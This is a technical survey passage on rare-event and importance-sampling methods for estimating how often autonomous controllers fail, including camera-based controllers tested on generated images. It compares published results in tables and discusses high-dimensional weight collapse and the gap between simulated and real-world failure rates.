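The table gives the average relative error and its standard deviation over repeated trials. Coverage is the share of true failures with at least one generated sample nearby. The last column gives the average number of samples the method needed to converge.

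| System and failure probability | Method | Relative error | Coverage | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, 0.0072 | Latent, cross-entropy | +48% ± 8 | 0.79 | 4,560 |
| | Latent, sequential | +48% ± 12 | 0.71 | 9,330 |
| | Original, cross-entropy | −54% ± 27 | 0.38 | 11,040 |
| | Original, sequential | +6% ± 15 | 0.57 | 12,030 |
| Racing car, 0.0062 | Latent, cross-entropy | −4% ± 1 | 0.81 | 29,900 |
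| | Latent, sequential | −4% ± 3 | 0.79 | 61,200 |
| | Original, cross-entropy | −1% ± 66 | 0.56 | 34,200 |
| | Original, sequential | +6% ± 28 | 0.71 | 63,150 |
| F-16, 0.0043 | Latent, cross-entropy | −61.5% ± 0.1 | 0.59 | 300,000 |
| | Latent, sequential | −61.4% ± 0.3 | 0.58 | 622,500 |
| | Original, cross-entropy | −100% ± 0 | 0.02 | 895,000 |
| | Original, sequential | −99.9% ± 0.3 | 0.10 | 652,500 |

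The racing car results support latent sampling most clearly. The cross-entropy method in the original space had a smaller average error, but its estimates varied too much for any single one to be reliable. In all three systems, the latent methods covered more of the true failures, and each needed fewer samples than its counterpart in the original space.

The robot is an exception on accuracy, because sequential importance sampling in the original space overestimated the failure probability by 6 per cent on average, while both latent methods overestimated it by 48 per cent. For the F-16, the original-space methods missed almost all of the failure probability, but the latent methods still missed 61 per cent of it. Repeated runs of the latent methods agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point, which would have given a tester false confidence in an estimate that made the aircraft look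 much safer than it was.

When two different sampling methods give the same wrong answer, the cause is probably something they share, here the ellipsoids or the flow. Changing coordinates preserves the failure probability only if the same outcomes count as failures in both spaces. An ellipsoid around latent codes contains different outcomes from one around the original points, so the two approaches were not estimating exactly the same probability. Kruse and colleagues point out that an ellipsoid can include outcomes that are not failures. For the F-16, they fitted it to a small subset of the training data, which may have left out parts of the failure region. Testers of a camera-based controller could avoid this error by running it on every generated image.

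These experiments compare two spaces to sample in and do not show that the method needs fewer simulations than plain sampling. Kruse and colleagues trained the flows on 100,000, 500,000 and one million simulations. At the stated failure probabilities, those simulations would contain about 720, 3,100 and 4,300 failures. Estimating the probabilities by counting these failures would have given relative errors of about 4, 2 and 1.5 per cent. The method could be worthwhile when the training data contain few failures, but the flow would then have to be accurate where it had few examples. None of the three systems uses images.

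### Neural bridge sampling

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) uses flows differently. It breaks one very small probability into a product of moderate ones, just as 10^−5 is the product of five factors of 0.1.

Let f(x) now measure safety, with failure when f is at or below γ. Sinha and colleagues define a series of unnormalised densities

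ρ_k(x) = p(x) exp(−β_k max(0, f(x) − γ))

With β_0 = 0, the series starts at the prior. As β_k grows, the safe inputs lose weight and the distribution approaches the failure distribution. If Z_k is the integral of ρ_k, then

P = (Z_1/Z_0) × (Z_2/Z_1) × … × (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of the final samples that fail)

The method estimates each ratio by bridge sampling, which uses samples from both neighbouring distributions. It averages √(ρ_k/ρ_{k−1}) over samples from the earlier distribution and divides the result by the average of √(ρ_{k−1}/ρ_k) over samples from the later one. The estimate is accurate only if the two distributions overlap well.

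At each stage, Sinha and colleagues train a flow that maps the current samples to something close to a standard Gaussian, so that neighbouring distributions overlap more after the mapping. The ratios stay the same because an invertible change of coordinates does not alter Z_k. The method also uses the gradient of f to move samples towards failure.

The table gives relative errors, which are the square roots of the published mean squared errors. Every method had the same budget of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000.

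| System | Random inputs | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Bridge sampling without flows | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 2 | 1.6 × 10^−5 | 49% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 100 | 2.3 × 10^−5 | 105% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 100 | 2.4 × 10^−4 | 29% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | 24 | 2.5 × 10^−5 | 104% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | 24 | 9.5 × 10^−6 | 98% | 89% | 35% |

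The car-on-a-hill example shows how a probability can complement a proof. Other researchers had proved that the controller reaches the goal when the car starts at rest from a range of positions. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, and the controller then failed about 16 times in a million. The failure region has such an irregular shape that bridge sampling without flows did worse than plain sampling.

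The rockets' random inputs describe wind gusts during landing. The flows added little to bridge sampling for Rocket 1, so their benefit depends on the shape of the failure region as well as the number of inputs.

The racing agents steer from images, but a conventional graphics program draws them, and the 24 random numbers describe the shape of the track. The agents' average scores were nearly the same (903 and 899), yet agent 1 had very low scores more than twice as often as agent 2. The table's errors for these agents leave out any bias, because the reference values came from only two million plain runs, which would contain roughly 50 failures for agent 1 and 19 for agent 2.

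### Weights for closed-loop episodes

An episode of many frames has many codes, and a single proposal for all of them is hard to fit. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, choose each step's random disturbance from a proposal that depends on the system's current state. Applied to latent codes, with an independent prior for each frame, the weight of an episode is

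w = [p(z_1)/q(z_1 | s_1)] × … × [p(z_T)/q(z_T | s_T)]

The probabilities of the starting state and of the vehicle's motion are the same in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel. Units also cancel in every factor, so episodes of different lengths can contribute to the same estimate, although their prior densities are not comparable.

Small neural networks compute the centre and spread of a Gaussian proposal from the state. To train these networks, the method keeps a set of episodes and repeatedly proposes replacements. It accepts each replacement with probability min(1, w̃′/w̃), where w̃ is the importance weight multiplied by a smooth score that rises from 0 to 1 as the episode approaches failure. It then refits the networks to the kept episodes.

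Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested four systems with failure probabilities between 2 × 10^−5 and 7 × 10^−5, using 50,000 episodes per estimate. Their method's average absolute error was between 6 and 18 per cent, compared with 28 to 81 per cent for plain sampling and 22 to 113 per cent for a cross-entropy method that ignored the state. Their method's error was 9 per cent on one of the systems, an F-16 with 1,200 random numbers per episode.

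Another was a pendulum that can fall left or right. The cross-entropy method sampled only one of these failures and underestimated the probability by 54 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. This is close to the underestimate of one half in the example with failures above 4 and below −4.

A third system came from a simulator built for detecting aircraft with a camera, but the researchers assumed perfect perception, so this test did not involve images either.

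### One likely failure or the whole distribution

Adaptive stress testing searches for the single most likely failure, while estimating the probability of failure requires samples from all the important kinds of failure. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) compare these aims in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. They train a diffusion model to generate disturbances, such as sensor errors, that cause failures.

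The diffusion model takes a requested safety margin as input and generates disturbances. Training starts with disturbances from the prior. In each round, the method generates disturbances for margins between the current threshold and failure, simulates them and measures the margins they actually produce. It then lowers the threshold so that a fixed share of the new samples fall below it, and retrains the model on all the samples collected so far that meet the threshold. This approach resembles the cross-entropy method, but a diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures, which a Gaussian cannot.

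The table gives results for the two problems that use the most random numbers. The reference failures came from plain sampling, which took two billion simulations for the lunar lander, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

| Problem | Method | Samples that fail | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 random numbers | Diffusion model | 67% | 0.88 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.03 |
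| | Cross-entropy method | 0% | none |
| F-16, 1,200 random numbers | Diffusion model | 69% | 0.98 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.002 |
| | Cross-entropy method | 42% | 0.34 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing produced failures most often, but they covered only a tiny part of the failure distribution. The diffusion model covered most of it. However, samples from the failure distribution are not enough to estimate P. Calculating importance weights also requires the proposal density at each sample, which a diffusion model's usual random sampler does not provide.

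The advantage also varies between problems. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained similar models to generate sensor errors that cause collisions at a road junction. In the rarest of four scenarios, 707 million plain simulations gave a failure probability of 1.45 × 10^−6. The cross-entropy method found no failures in that scenario, while 21 per cent of the diffusion model's samples failed. In the other three scenarios, at most 1.6 per cent of the diffusion model's samples failed, and in one of them the cross-entropy method produced failures nearly three times as often. The diffusion model still covered more of the true failures in every scenario.

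*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* compared both approaches on a commercial truck's driving software. The searches added errors to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in ahead. In evaluation, plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 episodes. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 per cent of 300 episodes, and the diffusion method in 3.1 per cent.

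The collisions from adaptive stress testing tended to follow one pattern. They were also much less likely, with an average log-probability of −2,870 compared with −1,491 for the diffusion method, although adaptive stress testing is meant to favour likely failures. The size of this gap is uncertain because the two averages may cover episodes of different lengths. However, some of the position errors pushed to the right when a collision required an error to the left, which shows that the search had not found the most likely failure. The diffusion method's nine collisions were more varied. No amount of braking could have prevented four of them, and the study attributes the other five to the planner.

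Despite its title, the study does not calculate importance weights or a failure probability. Neither 94.6 nor 3.1 per cent is the truck's collision rate, because both methods deliberately produce harmful errors. None of the 2,000 plain episodes had a collision, which shows only that the collision rate under the assumed errors is below about 0.15 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The assumed error distribution is an upper limit from a safety requirement, not a measurement of the truck's sensors.

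### Estimates for systems that use images

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often a neural network fails to detect the runway in camera images during an aircraft's landing approach. The images were generated with the X-Plane simulator at different approach angles and distances to the runway. The paper assumes that the angle follows a Gaussian with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and that shorter distances are more likely.

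Their method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is. In each round it tests three new settings: one where the model is uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. It then lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two settings and calculates

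P̂ = Σ p(x_i) g(x_i) / Σ p(x_i)

where g is 1 if the model predicts a failure at the grid point x_i and 0 if not. The density p is again a weight.

The estimate was 0.0058 after 999 images, of which the detector failed on 571. Plain sampling would have produced about six failures from the same number of images, with a relative error of about 41 per cent. Moss and colleagues had no true value to check the estimate against, but the method's errors were below 1 per cent on three artificial problems with known answers. They emphasise that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances, which flight records could improve.

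The grid limits this version to a few inputs, because 500 values for each of 16 latent entries would give about 10^43 points. The failures are also misses on single images, so the estimate does not describe an aircraft flying in closed loop.

The closest recent work with a large generator concerns climate. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and Williams, 2026) guides a population of weighted samples through a diffusion model towards a chosen rare event. On a diffusion model that imitates a climate simulation, the method accurately estimated probabilities between 10^−3 and 10^−5 and was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling. The event depends only on the model's output, so there is no controller to run.

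No published study appears to have used importance sampling over an image generator's latent codes to estimate the failure probability of a camera-based controller. The taxiing image generator of Katz and colleagues would be a manageable first case because its latent code has only two entries per image. At one image per second, a 20-second episode has 40 entries, far fewer than the 1,200 random numbers in the F-16 tests.

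## Importance sampling when the latent space has many dimensions

A whole taxiing episode has 40 latent entries, while a single StyleGAN image has 512 and 20 images have 10,240. In spaces this large, a proposal that differs only slightly from the prior in every entry can make the estimate unreliable, because a few draws then get nearly all the importance weight.

### How the weights collapse

Suppose a tester wants more unusual images and draws codes from a Gaussian centred at the origin with standard deviation s instead of 1. Averaged over all draws, failing or not, the importance weights should come to exactly 1. How quickly the average settles there depends on the mean squared weight. For a code with one entry, this is

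∫ p(z)²/q(z) dz = (s/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−z² (1 − 1/(2s²))) dz = s²/√(2s² − 1)

The entries are independent, so the mean squared weight of a code with d entries is the product of d such factors:

mean of w² = (s²/√(2s² − 1))^d

With s = 1.2, each factor is only 1.05, but the product grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The last column of the table gives the number of draws needed to reduce the relative error of the average weight to 10 per cent.

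| Entries d | Mean squared weight | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 610 |
| 100 | 130 | 13,000 |
| 512 | 8 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^12 |

Importance sampling becomes unreliable in many dimensions because nearly all random codes lie in a thin shell. When codes have 512 entries, those drawn from the prior have norms near 22.6, while those drawn from the proposal have norms near 27.2. Only about two proposal draws in 100 million have a norm of 22.6 or less. A typical proposal draw has a weight of about 4 × 10^−9, and a code with norm 22.6 has a weight of nearly four million. A tester who makes a million draws will almost certainly see none of the codes that should dominate the average.

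Small errors in the proposal's centre can also greatly increase the mean squared weight. Suppose failure depends only on the first entry, but the proposal is centred at 0.2 instead of zero in each of the other 511 entries. This multiplies the mean squared weight by exp(511 × 0.2²), or about 750 million. Such errors arise when a tester estimates the centre from failing codes. The average of 100 equally weighted codes is typically off by 0.1 in each entry, which multiplies the mean squared weight by about 170. With 1,000 codes, the factor is only 1.7.

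### The design point and the important ring

Structural engineers faced this problem long before anyone searched the latent space of an image generator. They estimate how often a structure fails when its loads and materials vary at random, and they usually convert the random inputs to independent standard Gaussian variables first. Their traditional methods start from the most likely failure, which they call the design point. It is the failing point nearest the origin. Vořechovský (2022), in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, notes that the design point may not have the highest probability density of all failing points once the inputs are converted back to their original units.

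If the boundary between safe and failing points is flat and lies at distance β from the origin, the failure probability is exactly Φ(−β), the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below −β. For other boundaries, engineers use the same formula as an approximation, or centre a proposal at the design point.

*A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) showed that procedures that work well in low dimensions may become impractical as the dimension grows, though some kinds of Monte Carlo simulation still work. In *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008) attributed this difficulty to the geometry of Gaussian space. Typical codes lie in a thin shell, which engineers sometimes call the important ring, as Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) note in *Niching Importance Sampling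 for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*. The design point can lie far inside this ring. Katafygiotis and Zuev questioned the design point's significance for strongly nonlinear problems and concluded that choosing a good fixed proposal for a general problem of this kind is practically impossible.

The exception is a flat boundary, as in the earlier example of a 512-entry code that causes failure when its first entry exceeds 4. There the design point has norm 4, while typical failing codes have norm near 23. Broccardo and Royset (2026), in *Beyond the Design Point*, stress that the design point describes the edge of the failure region and not its interior. For a flat boundary, they give the average depth of a failure along the design direction as φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. This is 4.23 at β = 4. The rest of a failing code's length comes from the other 511 directions,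 so a typical failing code points about 79 degrees away from the design point.

A proposal centred at the design point needs only about 450 runs for a relative error of 10 per cent, because the weights vary only along the design direction. If the centre is still at distance 4 but is 30 degrees away from the design direction, the number of runs rises to about 37,000.

### Curved and scattered failure regions

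As an extreme case of a curved failure boundary, suppose the controller fails whenever the norm of its 512-entry code exceeds 25.5. The probability that a random code fails is about 3.2 × 10^−5, as in the flat example. The nearest failing points form a sphere of radius 25.5, and the flat-boundary formula gives Φ(−25.5), or about 10^−143. If the tester picks one point on the sphere and centres a proposal there, the draws have norms near 34. Almost every draw fails, yet the failure probability estimated from a million draws would be below 10^−80. The estimate is far too low because the proposal lengthens codes in one direction, whereas failures among random codes are slightly too long in a great many directions at once.

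Real boundaries usually lie between these extremes. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* argues that the flat approximation may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems but gives no measure of its own accuracy. A tester would have to assess that separately.

Scattered failures cause a different difficulty, because each failure region needs its own part of the proposal. A controller might fail on generated images with puddles, worn lines or low sun, each in a different part of the latent space. Kinnear and DiazDelaO point out that with very many regions, modelling each one could take more runs than plain sampling.

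### Proposals for direction and radius

One remedy is to build the proposal around the ring. A code can be written as z = r a, where r is its norm and a is a vector of length one that gives its direction. The von Mises–Fisher–Nakagami mixture models the two separately. Within each component of the mixture, the direction has a density proportional to

exp(κ μᵀa)

where μ is the central direction and κ sets how tightly directions cluster around it. The norm follows a Nakagami distribution, whose density is proportional to

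r^(2m−1) exp(−m r²/Ω)

With κ = 0, m = d/2 and Ω = d, a component reproduces the standard Gaussian prior exactly. The family can therefore favour certain directions while keeping samples on the shell, which a widened Gaussian cannot do. For a latent vector with 512 entries, one component of the mixture has about 515 parameters to estimate, compared with 131,840 for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

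Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, say that the cross-entropy method can use mixtures like these in up to a few hundred dimensions, because fitting them takes many samples. The tester must also choose the number of components. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, start with 20 components and let the algorithm delete the unnecessary ones. They also mix in a second, heavy-tailed distribution for the norm, which makes codes with very large norms fairly common, so that early rounds explore further from the origin.

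On a problem with two inputs and three failure regions, the standard three-component mixture tended to miss one region. Its average estimate was wrong by 24 per cent, and doubling the components raised the error to 31 per cent. The new method's error was 8 per cent. The heavy tail helps less as dimension grows, because it places draws outside the shell where failures lie. Gao and Karniadakis therefore make the tail lighter in higher dimensions, though they varied the dimension only up to 20.

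### Subset simulation

Subset simulation estimates the failure probability without importance weights, by writing it as a product of larger probabilities. Each is the probability that a code comes closer to failure, given that it reached the previous stage's threshold. The tester first runs the controller on codes from the prior and keeps the 10 per cent that came closest to failing. Starting from these, Markov chains generate new codes from the prior, restricted to codes that meet the threshold the kept codes reached. The tester repeats the selection and sampling until enough codes fail. For a failure probability of 3.2 × 10^−5, this takes four stages with probability 0.1 and a final stage with probability 0.32.

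With 1,000 codes per stage, the whole calculation takes about 5,000 runs. Its relative error would be about 20 per cent if the codes were independent, but successive codes in a chain resemble each other, so the real error is larger.

The standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm fails for these chains in high dimensions because it proposes a change to all entries at once. It accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old, or 1 if the density rises. If each of 512 entries changes by a random amount with standard deviation 0.8, the squared norm grows by about 328 and the acceptance probability is typically around e^−164, so in practice the chain never moves. The modified version accepts or rejects the change to each entry separately, using only that entry's density, and then checks whether the complete code still meets the threshold. Many entries therefore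 change at every step while the code stays on the shell. Katafygiotis and Zuev explain geometrically why the modified algorithm works where the standard one does not.

Whatever the dimension, subset simulation can miss the most important failures, because it moves towards codes that look close to failure and these may lead elsewhere. Kinnear and DiazDelaO illustrate this with a safety margin that depends on two Gaussian inputs, x_1 and x_2. The system fails when the margin reaches zero, which happens if x_1 exceeds 4 or x_2 exceeds 5. The first condition accounts for 99 per cent of failures. As x_1 rises from zero to 3.5, its part of the margin shrinks only from 0.85 to 0.5, then drops sharply. The part that depends on x_2 falls steeply at first, from 2.3 to 0.3 by x_2 = 2, and slowly afterwards. A search that follows the smallest margins therefore tends to move towards large x_2 and miss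 nearly all of the failure probability. A camera-based controller could mislead the search in the same way if glare hardly affected its steering until the centreline was completely hidden.

Vořechovský raises a related objection. Such a method uses the margin's values to guide its search toward failure, so two margin functions that agree on which inputs fail can still lead to different estimates. For a taxiing controller, the result might depend on whether the tester measures closeness to failure by the aircraft's distance from the runway edge or by its heading.

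### Searching for separate failure regions

Kinnear and DiazDelaO propose niching importance sampling, which tries to find every important region before it fits a proposal. It runs one chain at a time towards failure and stores where each chain ends. To decide whether a new code belongs to a region it has already explored, it tests the midpoint between that code and a stored one. If the midpoint is further from failure than both codes, the two codes probably belong to different regions. Later chains must stay out of explored regions. The method then runs chains inside the regions it has found, fits a von Mises–Fisher–Nakagami mixture to their codes, and computes an ordinary importance sampling estimate.

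The table compares it with the improved cross-entropy method and sequential importance sampling. The improved cross-entropy method fits the same kind of mixture in stages and replaces the yes-or-no failure test with a smooth score, so that every sample contributes to the fit. Sequential importance sampling is closely related to subset simulation. Each cell gives the average estimate over 100 runs and the spread between runs as a percentage of that average.

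| Problem and number of inputs | Reference probability | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross-entropy | Niching importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part margin, 100 | 3.2 × 10^−5 | 3.0 × 10^−5, 231% | 2.7 × 10^−7, 24% | 3.1 × 10^−5, 10% |
| Masses on springs, 100 | 2.5 × 10^−5 | 2.1 × 10^−5, 310% | 7.9 × 10^−6, 6% | 2.2 × 10^−5, 12% |
| Vehicle suspension, 300 | 1.3 × 10^−6 | 1.5 × 10^−8, 652% | 5.4 × 10^−11, 991% | 1.3 × 10^−6, 12% |
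| Financial losses, 252 | 1.1 × 10^−5 | 1.1 × 10^−5, 145% | 1.1 × 10^−5, 9% | 1.0 × 10^−5, 8% |

In the first row, the improved cross-entropy method found the minor region and missed the main one, so its estimate is close to 2.9 × 10^−7, the probability that x_2 exceeds 5. Sequential importance sampling has a good average in that row only because occasional large estimates offset many that are far too low, so a single run would probably give a bad estimate.

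The dimensions in the first three rows are somewhat artificial. The original problems have two or three inputs, and the high-dimensional versions replace each input with a scaled sum of many new ones, so only two or three directions matter. The financial problem depends on all its inputs, but it has one important failure region, and the improved cross-entropy method did just as well on this problem with fewer runs.

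The number of simulations also grows with dimension. Each time niching importance sampling updates its chains, it uses about 30 controller runs per input dimension for each important region. With one region, that is about 15,000 runs per update for a 512-entry code and about 300,000 for 20 images with separate codes. By default, the method also stops searching after about ten starting points, so a controller with more than about ten important regions would almost certainly appear safer than it is.

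### Restricting the proposal to a few directions

If only a few latent directions affect whether the controller fails, a tester can change the proposal in those directions and leave it equal to the prior in all others. The unchanged directions cancel in the weight, as in the flat example. The tester still has to find the directions that affect failure.

At each sample, Uribe and colleagues calculate the gradient of the logarithm of a smooth failure score with respect to the inputs. They multiply each gradient by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices. The directions along which the score changes strongly stand out in this average and span what they call the failure-informed subspace. An ordinary Gaussian fitted within this subspace is usually enough for importance sampling. A tester could obtain the gradients by backpropagation if the generator, the controller and the model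 of the vehicle's motion are all differentiable, but not for a closed commercial system.

El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, use no gradients. They first examined why the ordinary cross-entropy method becomes inaccurate in high dimension, using a flat failure boundary at distance 3 from the origin, where the failure probability is 0.00135 in any dimension. With a Gaussian proposal that had a full covariance matrix, the ordinary method was clearly inaccurate from about 15 dimensions, and its improved form from about 25. The error came from estimating that matrix, since a Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance stayed accurate, as did one for which the method estimated only the mean and variance of each entry.

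One remedy is to estimate the variance only along the direction of the average failing code and keep it at 1 in every other direction. If failure depends on a few directions, the failing codes' components in the other directions average out to zero, so the average points along a direction that affects failure. This method needs no additional simulation and gave accurate estimates in 200 dimensions and above. It suits problems with one failure region, because if the controller fails both above 4 and below −4 on the same entry, the average failing code is zero and doesn't define a direction.

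*Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and Simatos, 2026) explains mathematically why the covariance is so hard to estimate. It assumes that failure depends on a limited number of directions and that the condition defining each stage does not become ever rarer as the dimension d grows. Under these assumptions, the number of samples per dimension must be large compared with the largest importance weight. If λ is the proposal's smallest variance in any direction, it is sufficient, and in some cases necessary, for the number of samples to grow faster than d^(1/λ). This means faster than d² when λ = 0.5 and faster than d⁴ when λ = 0.25.

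Failing codes often vary little in the direction that causes failure, so an adaptive method fits a proposal that is narrow in that direction. The narrow proposal makes the next covariance estimate worse, and the error carries over from round to round. In tests with 100 and 334 dimensions, Beh and colleagues found that the standard cross-entropy method either did not converge or gave errors close to 100 per cent. Projecting onto the average failing code worked well for a flat boundary and for a financial problem. It also helped with a curved boundary, but the estimates for it remained poor.

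It is unclear whether camera-based controllers depend on only a few latent directions. Steering might respond mainly to how visible the centreline is, but a generator can hide a line in many ways. In closed loop, the relevant direction may also change with the vehicle's position. The state-dependent proposals described earlier are one way to handle this change, and they scaled to 1,200 random numbers in the F-16 test.

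### Effective sample size

Testers commonly check for weight collapse with the effective sample size. Writing v_i for the weight of draw i if it fails, and zero if it does not, the formula is

N_eff = (v_1 + … + v_N)² / (v_1² + … + v_N²)

N_eff equals N when all N draws fail with equal weights, and is close to 1 when one draw carries nearly all the weight. The relative error of the estimated failure probability is roughly √(1/N_eff − 1/N).

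The check is good at detecting the kind of collapse in the first example. If a tester draws 1,000 codes with 512 entries each and s = 1.2, the effective sample size of the full set of weights is usually only two or three.

The effective sample size cannot detect a failure region that no draw has reached. In the earlier example with failures above 4 and below −4, a proposal centred at 4 misses half of the failure probability. Yet after 1,000 runs its effective sample size is about 180, the same as if the region below −4 did not exist. That size corresponds to a relative error of only 7 per cent.

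Repeating the calculation does not help if every run misses the same region. In the problem with masses on springs, the improved cross-entropy method gave estimates of about a third of the correct value, with a spread of only 6 per cent between runs. The estimate from the standard mixture that Gao and Karniadakis tested was wrong by 24 per cent, with a spread of 7 per cent.

A tester can look for missing regions by drawing random codes and examining the near misses, which are common enough to find without a special proposal. This often helps, but near misses can come mostly from regions that produce few of the failures. In the problem with the two-part margin, about 3.6 per cent of random inputs bring the margin below 0.5. Only about one in 150 of these comes from the region that accounts for 99 per cent of failures, so 1,000 near misses would include six or seven from it.

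## From a probability under the generator to a failure rate in the world

Testing a controller on a generator's images measures only how often it fails on those images, even if the tester finds every failure region and runs the controller a billion times. Its failure rate in the world depends on how often a real camera records images that cause failures.

### A bound on the error

Let p_real and p_gen be the densities of real and generated images, and let A be the set of images on which the controller fails. The two failure probabilities differ by

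P_real − P_gen = ∫_A (p_real(x) − p_gen(x)) dx

This integral is largest when A contains exactly the images that are more common in reality than in the generator's output. Both densities total one, so the excess of p_real over those images equals its shortfall over all the others, and each is half of the total absolute difference. For any controller, therefore,

|P_real − P_gen| ≤ ½ ∫ |p_real(x) − p_gen(x)| dx

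The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For closed-loop failures, x is the whole sequence of images in an episode.

If the estimated failure probability is one in a million and the distance is 0.001, the true rate can be anywhere from zero to about 0.001, a thousand times the estimate. The rate reaches the upper end if one real image in a thousand shows a puddle, the generator never produces puddles, and the controller fails at every puddle.

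A total variation distance of 0.001 is very hard to detect. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the distance equals 1 − 2R, where R is the error rate of the best possible classifier on an equal mix of real and generated images. At a distance of 0.001, that classifier would be right 50.05 per cent of the time. A trained classifier has at least as high an error rate as the best one, so it gives only a lower bound on the distance, which can show that a generator is poor but not that it is good enough. Measuring one classifier's accuracy precisely enough to detect a distance of one in a million would take about 10^12 images.

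If the comparison uses raw pixels, the distance is probably 1 for most GANs, because their images lie on a low-dimensional surface. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that if real images also lie on such a surface, a perfect discriminator exists unless the two surfaces line up exactly somewhere. Arjovsky and Bottou also trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes through its data, froze the generator each time and trained a new discriminator. The new discriminator's error quickly fell to almost zero, even when the generated images looked very good. With a distance of 1, the bound allows any failure rate from 0 to 1.

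A controller ignores many of the differences between real and generated images that a discriminator can find. A tester could therefore compare only the distributions of the taxiing network's position and heading estimates for real and generated images of the same state. The distance between these distributions is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the images. Katz and colleagues made an informal comparison of this kind and found that the estimates were similarly noisy on both kinds of image, and that simulated paths from nine starting positions looked alike. Nine paths could reveal a large difference, but they are too few to reveal a difference that affects one episode in a thousand.

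Small differences also add up in closed loop. If the distance for each new estimate is at most ε regardless of what happened earlier in the episode, the distance for T images is at most Tε. With 20 images and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.02.

Robotics engineers face the same problem when they move from a simulator to a physical robot. In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and add α to the upper confidence limit from the simulations. Three million simulations without a failure give a limit of one in a million at 95 per cent confidence. An allowance of α = 0.001 raises that limit to 0.001001, and further simulation can hardly lower it. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult. The allowances they tested on a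 simulated walking robot (0.05, 0.1 and 0.15) are far too large for rare failures.

### How training data sets the rate

A generator that imitates its training set perfectly also reproduces how often each condition appears there. Engineers often collect data to cover all conditions evenly, which makes rare conditions more common in the training set than in the world.

Katz and colleagues, for example, spread 10,000 runway states uniformly over positions up to 11 metres either side of the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees either way. In 18 per cent of these states the aircraft is more than 9 metres from the centreline, and in 9 per cent it has left the runway. Fewer than 1 per cent are within 1 metre and 3 degrees of perfect alignment. If a real aircraft's position followed a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 metres, it would be more than 9 metres out only about seven times in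 a million. Uniform sampling would then overstate the failure rate of a controller that failed only beyond 9 metres by a factor of about 27,000.

The generator of Katz and colleagues takes the state as an input, so a tester can avoid this error by drawing starting states from records of real taxiing. A generator without that input would represent position in the latent code, and its prior would reproduce the uniform sampling. The same happens in a conditional generator for anything the code still represents, such as the weather.

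Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, separate these two effects for TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They replaced the camera and network with a table of how often TaxiNet gives each estimate in each state, computed from 11,108 images. They divided each count by the number of images of that state, so too many images of one state do not distort the result, although the mix of lighting within a state still does. They explicitly assume that the images are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same in operation.

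Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much the failure rate depends on lighting. They split a set of TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading estimates were right for 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. For an aircraft that usually starts on the centreline and well aligned, the worst-case probability of straying too far within 40 steps was 3.0 per cent in bright light and 55.1 per cent in the dark. Redrawing the lighting at every step, in the proportions of the original data, gave 30.7 per cent. If the lighting instead stayed the same throughout each episode, an airport where 5 per cent of taxiing happens in the dark would have a failure rate of at most 5.6 per cent.

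A tester who knows the real proportions can correct the estimate by again using importance weights, here each condition's real share divided by its share in the training data. The tester must also know which codes produce dark images, and weighting cannot correct for a condition that is missing from the training data.

### Bad frames in a row

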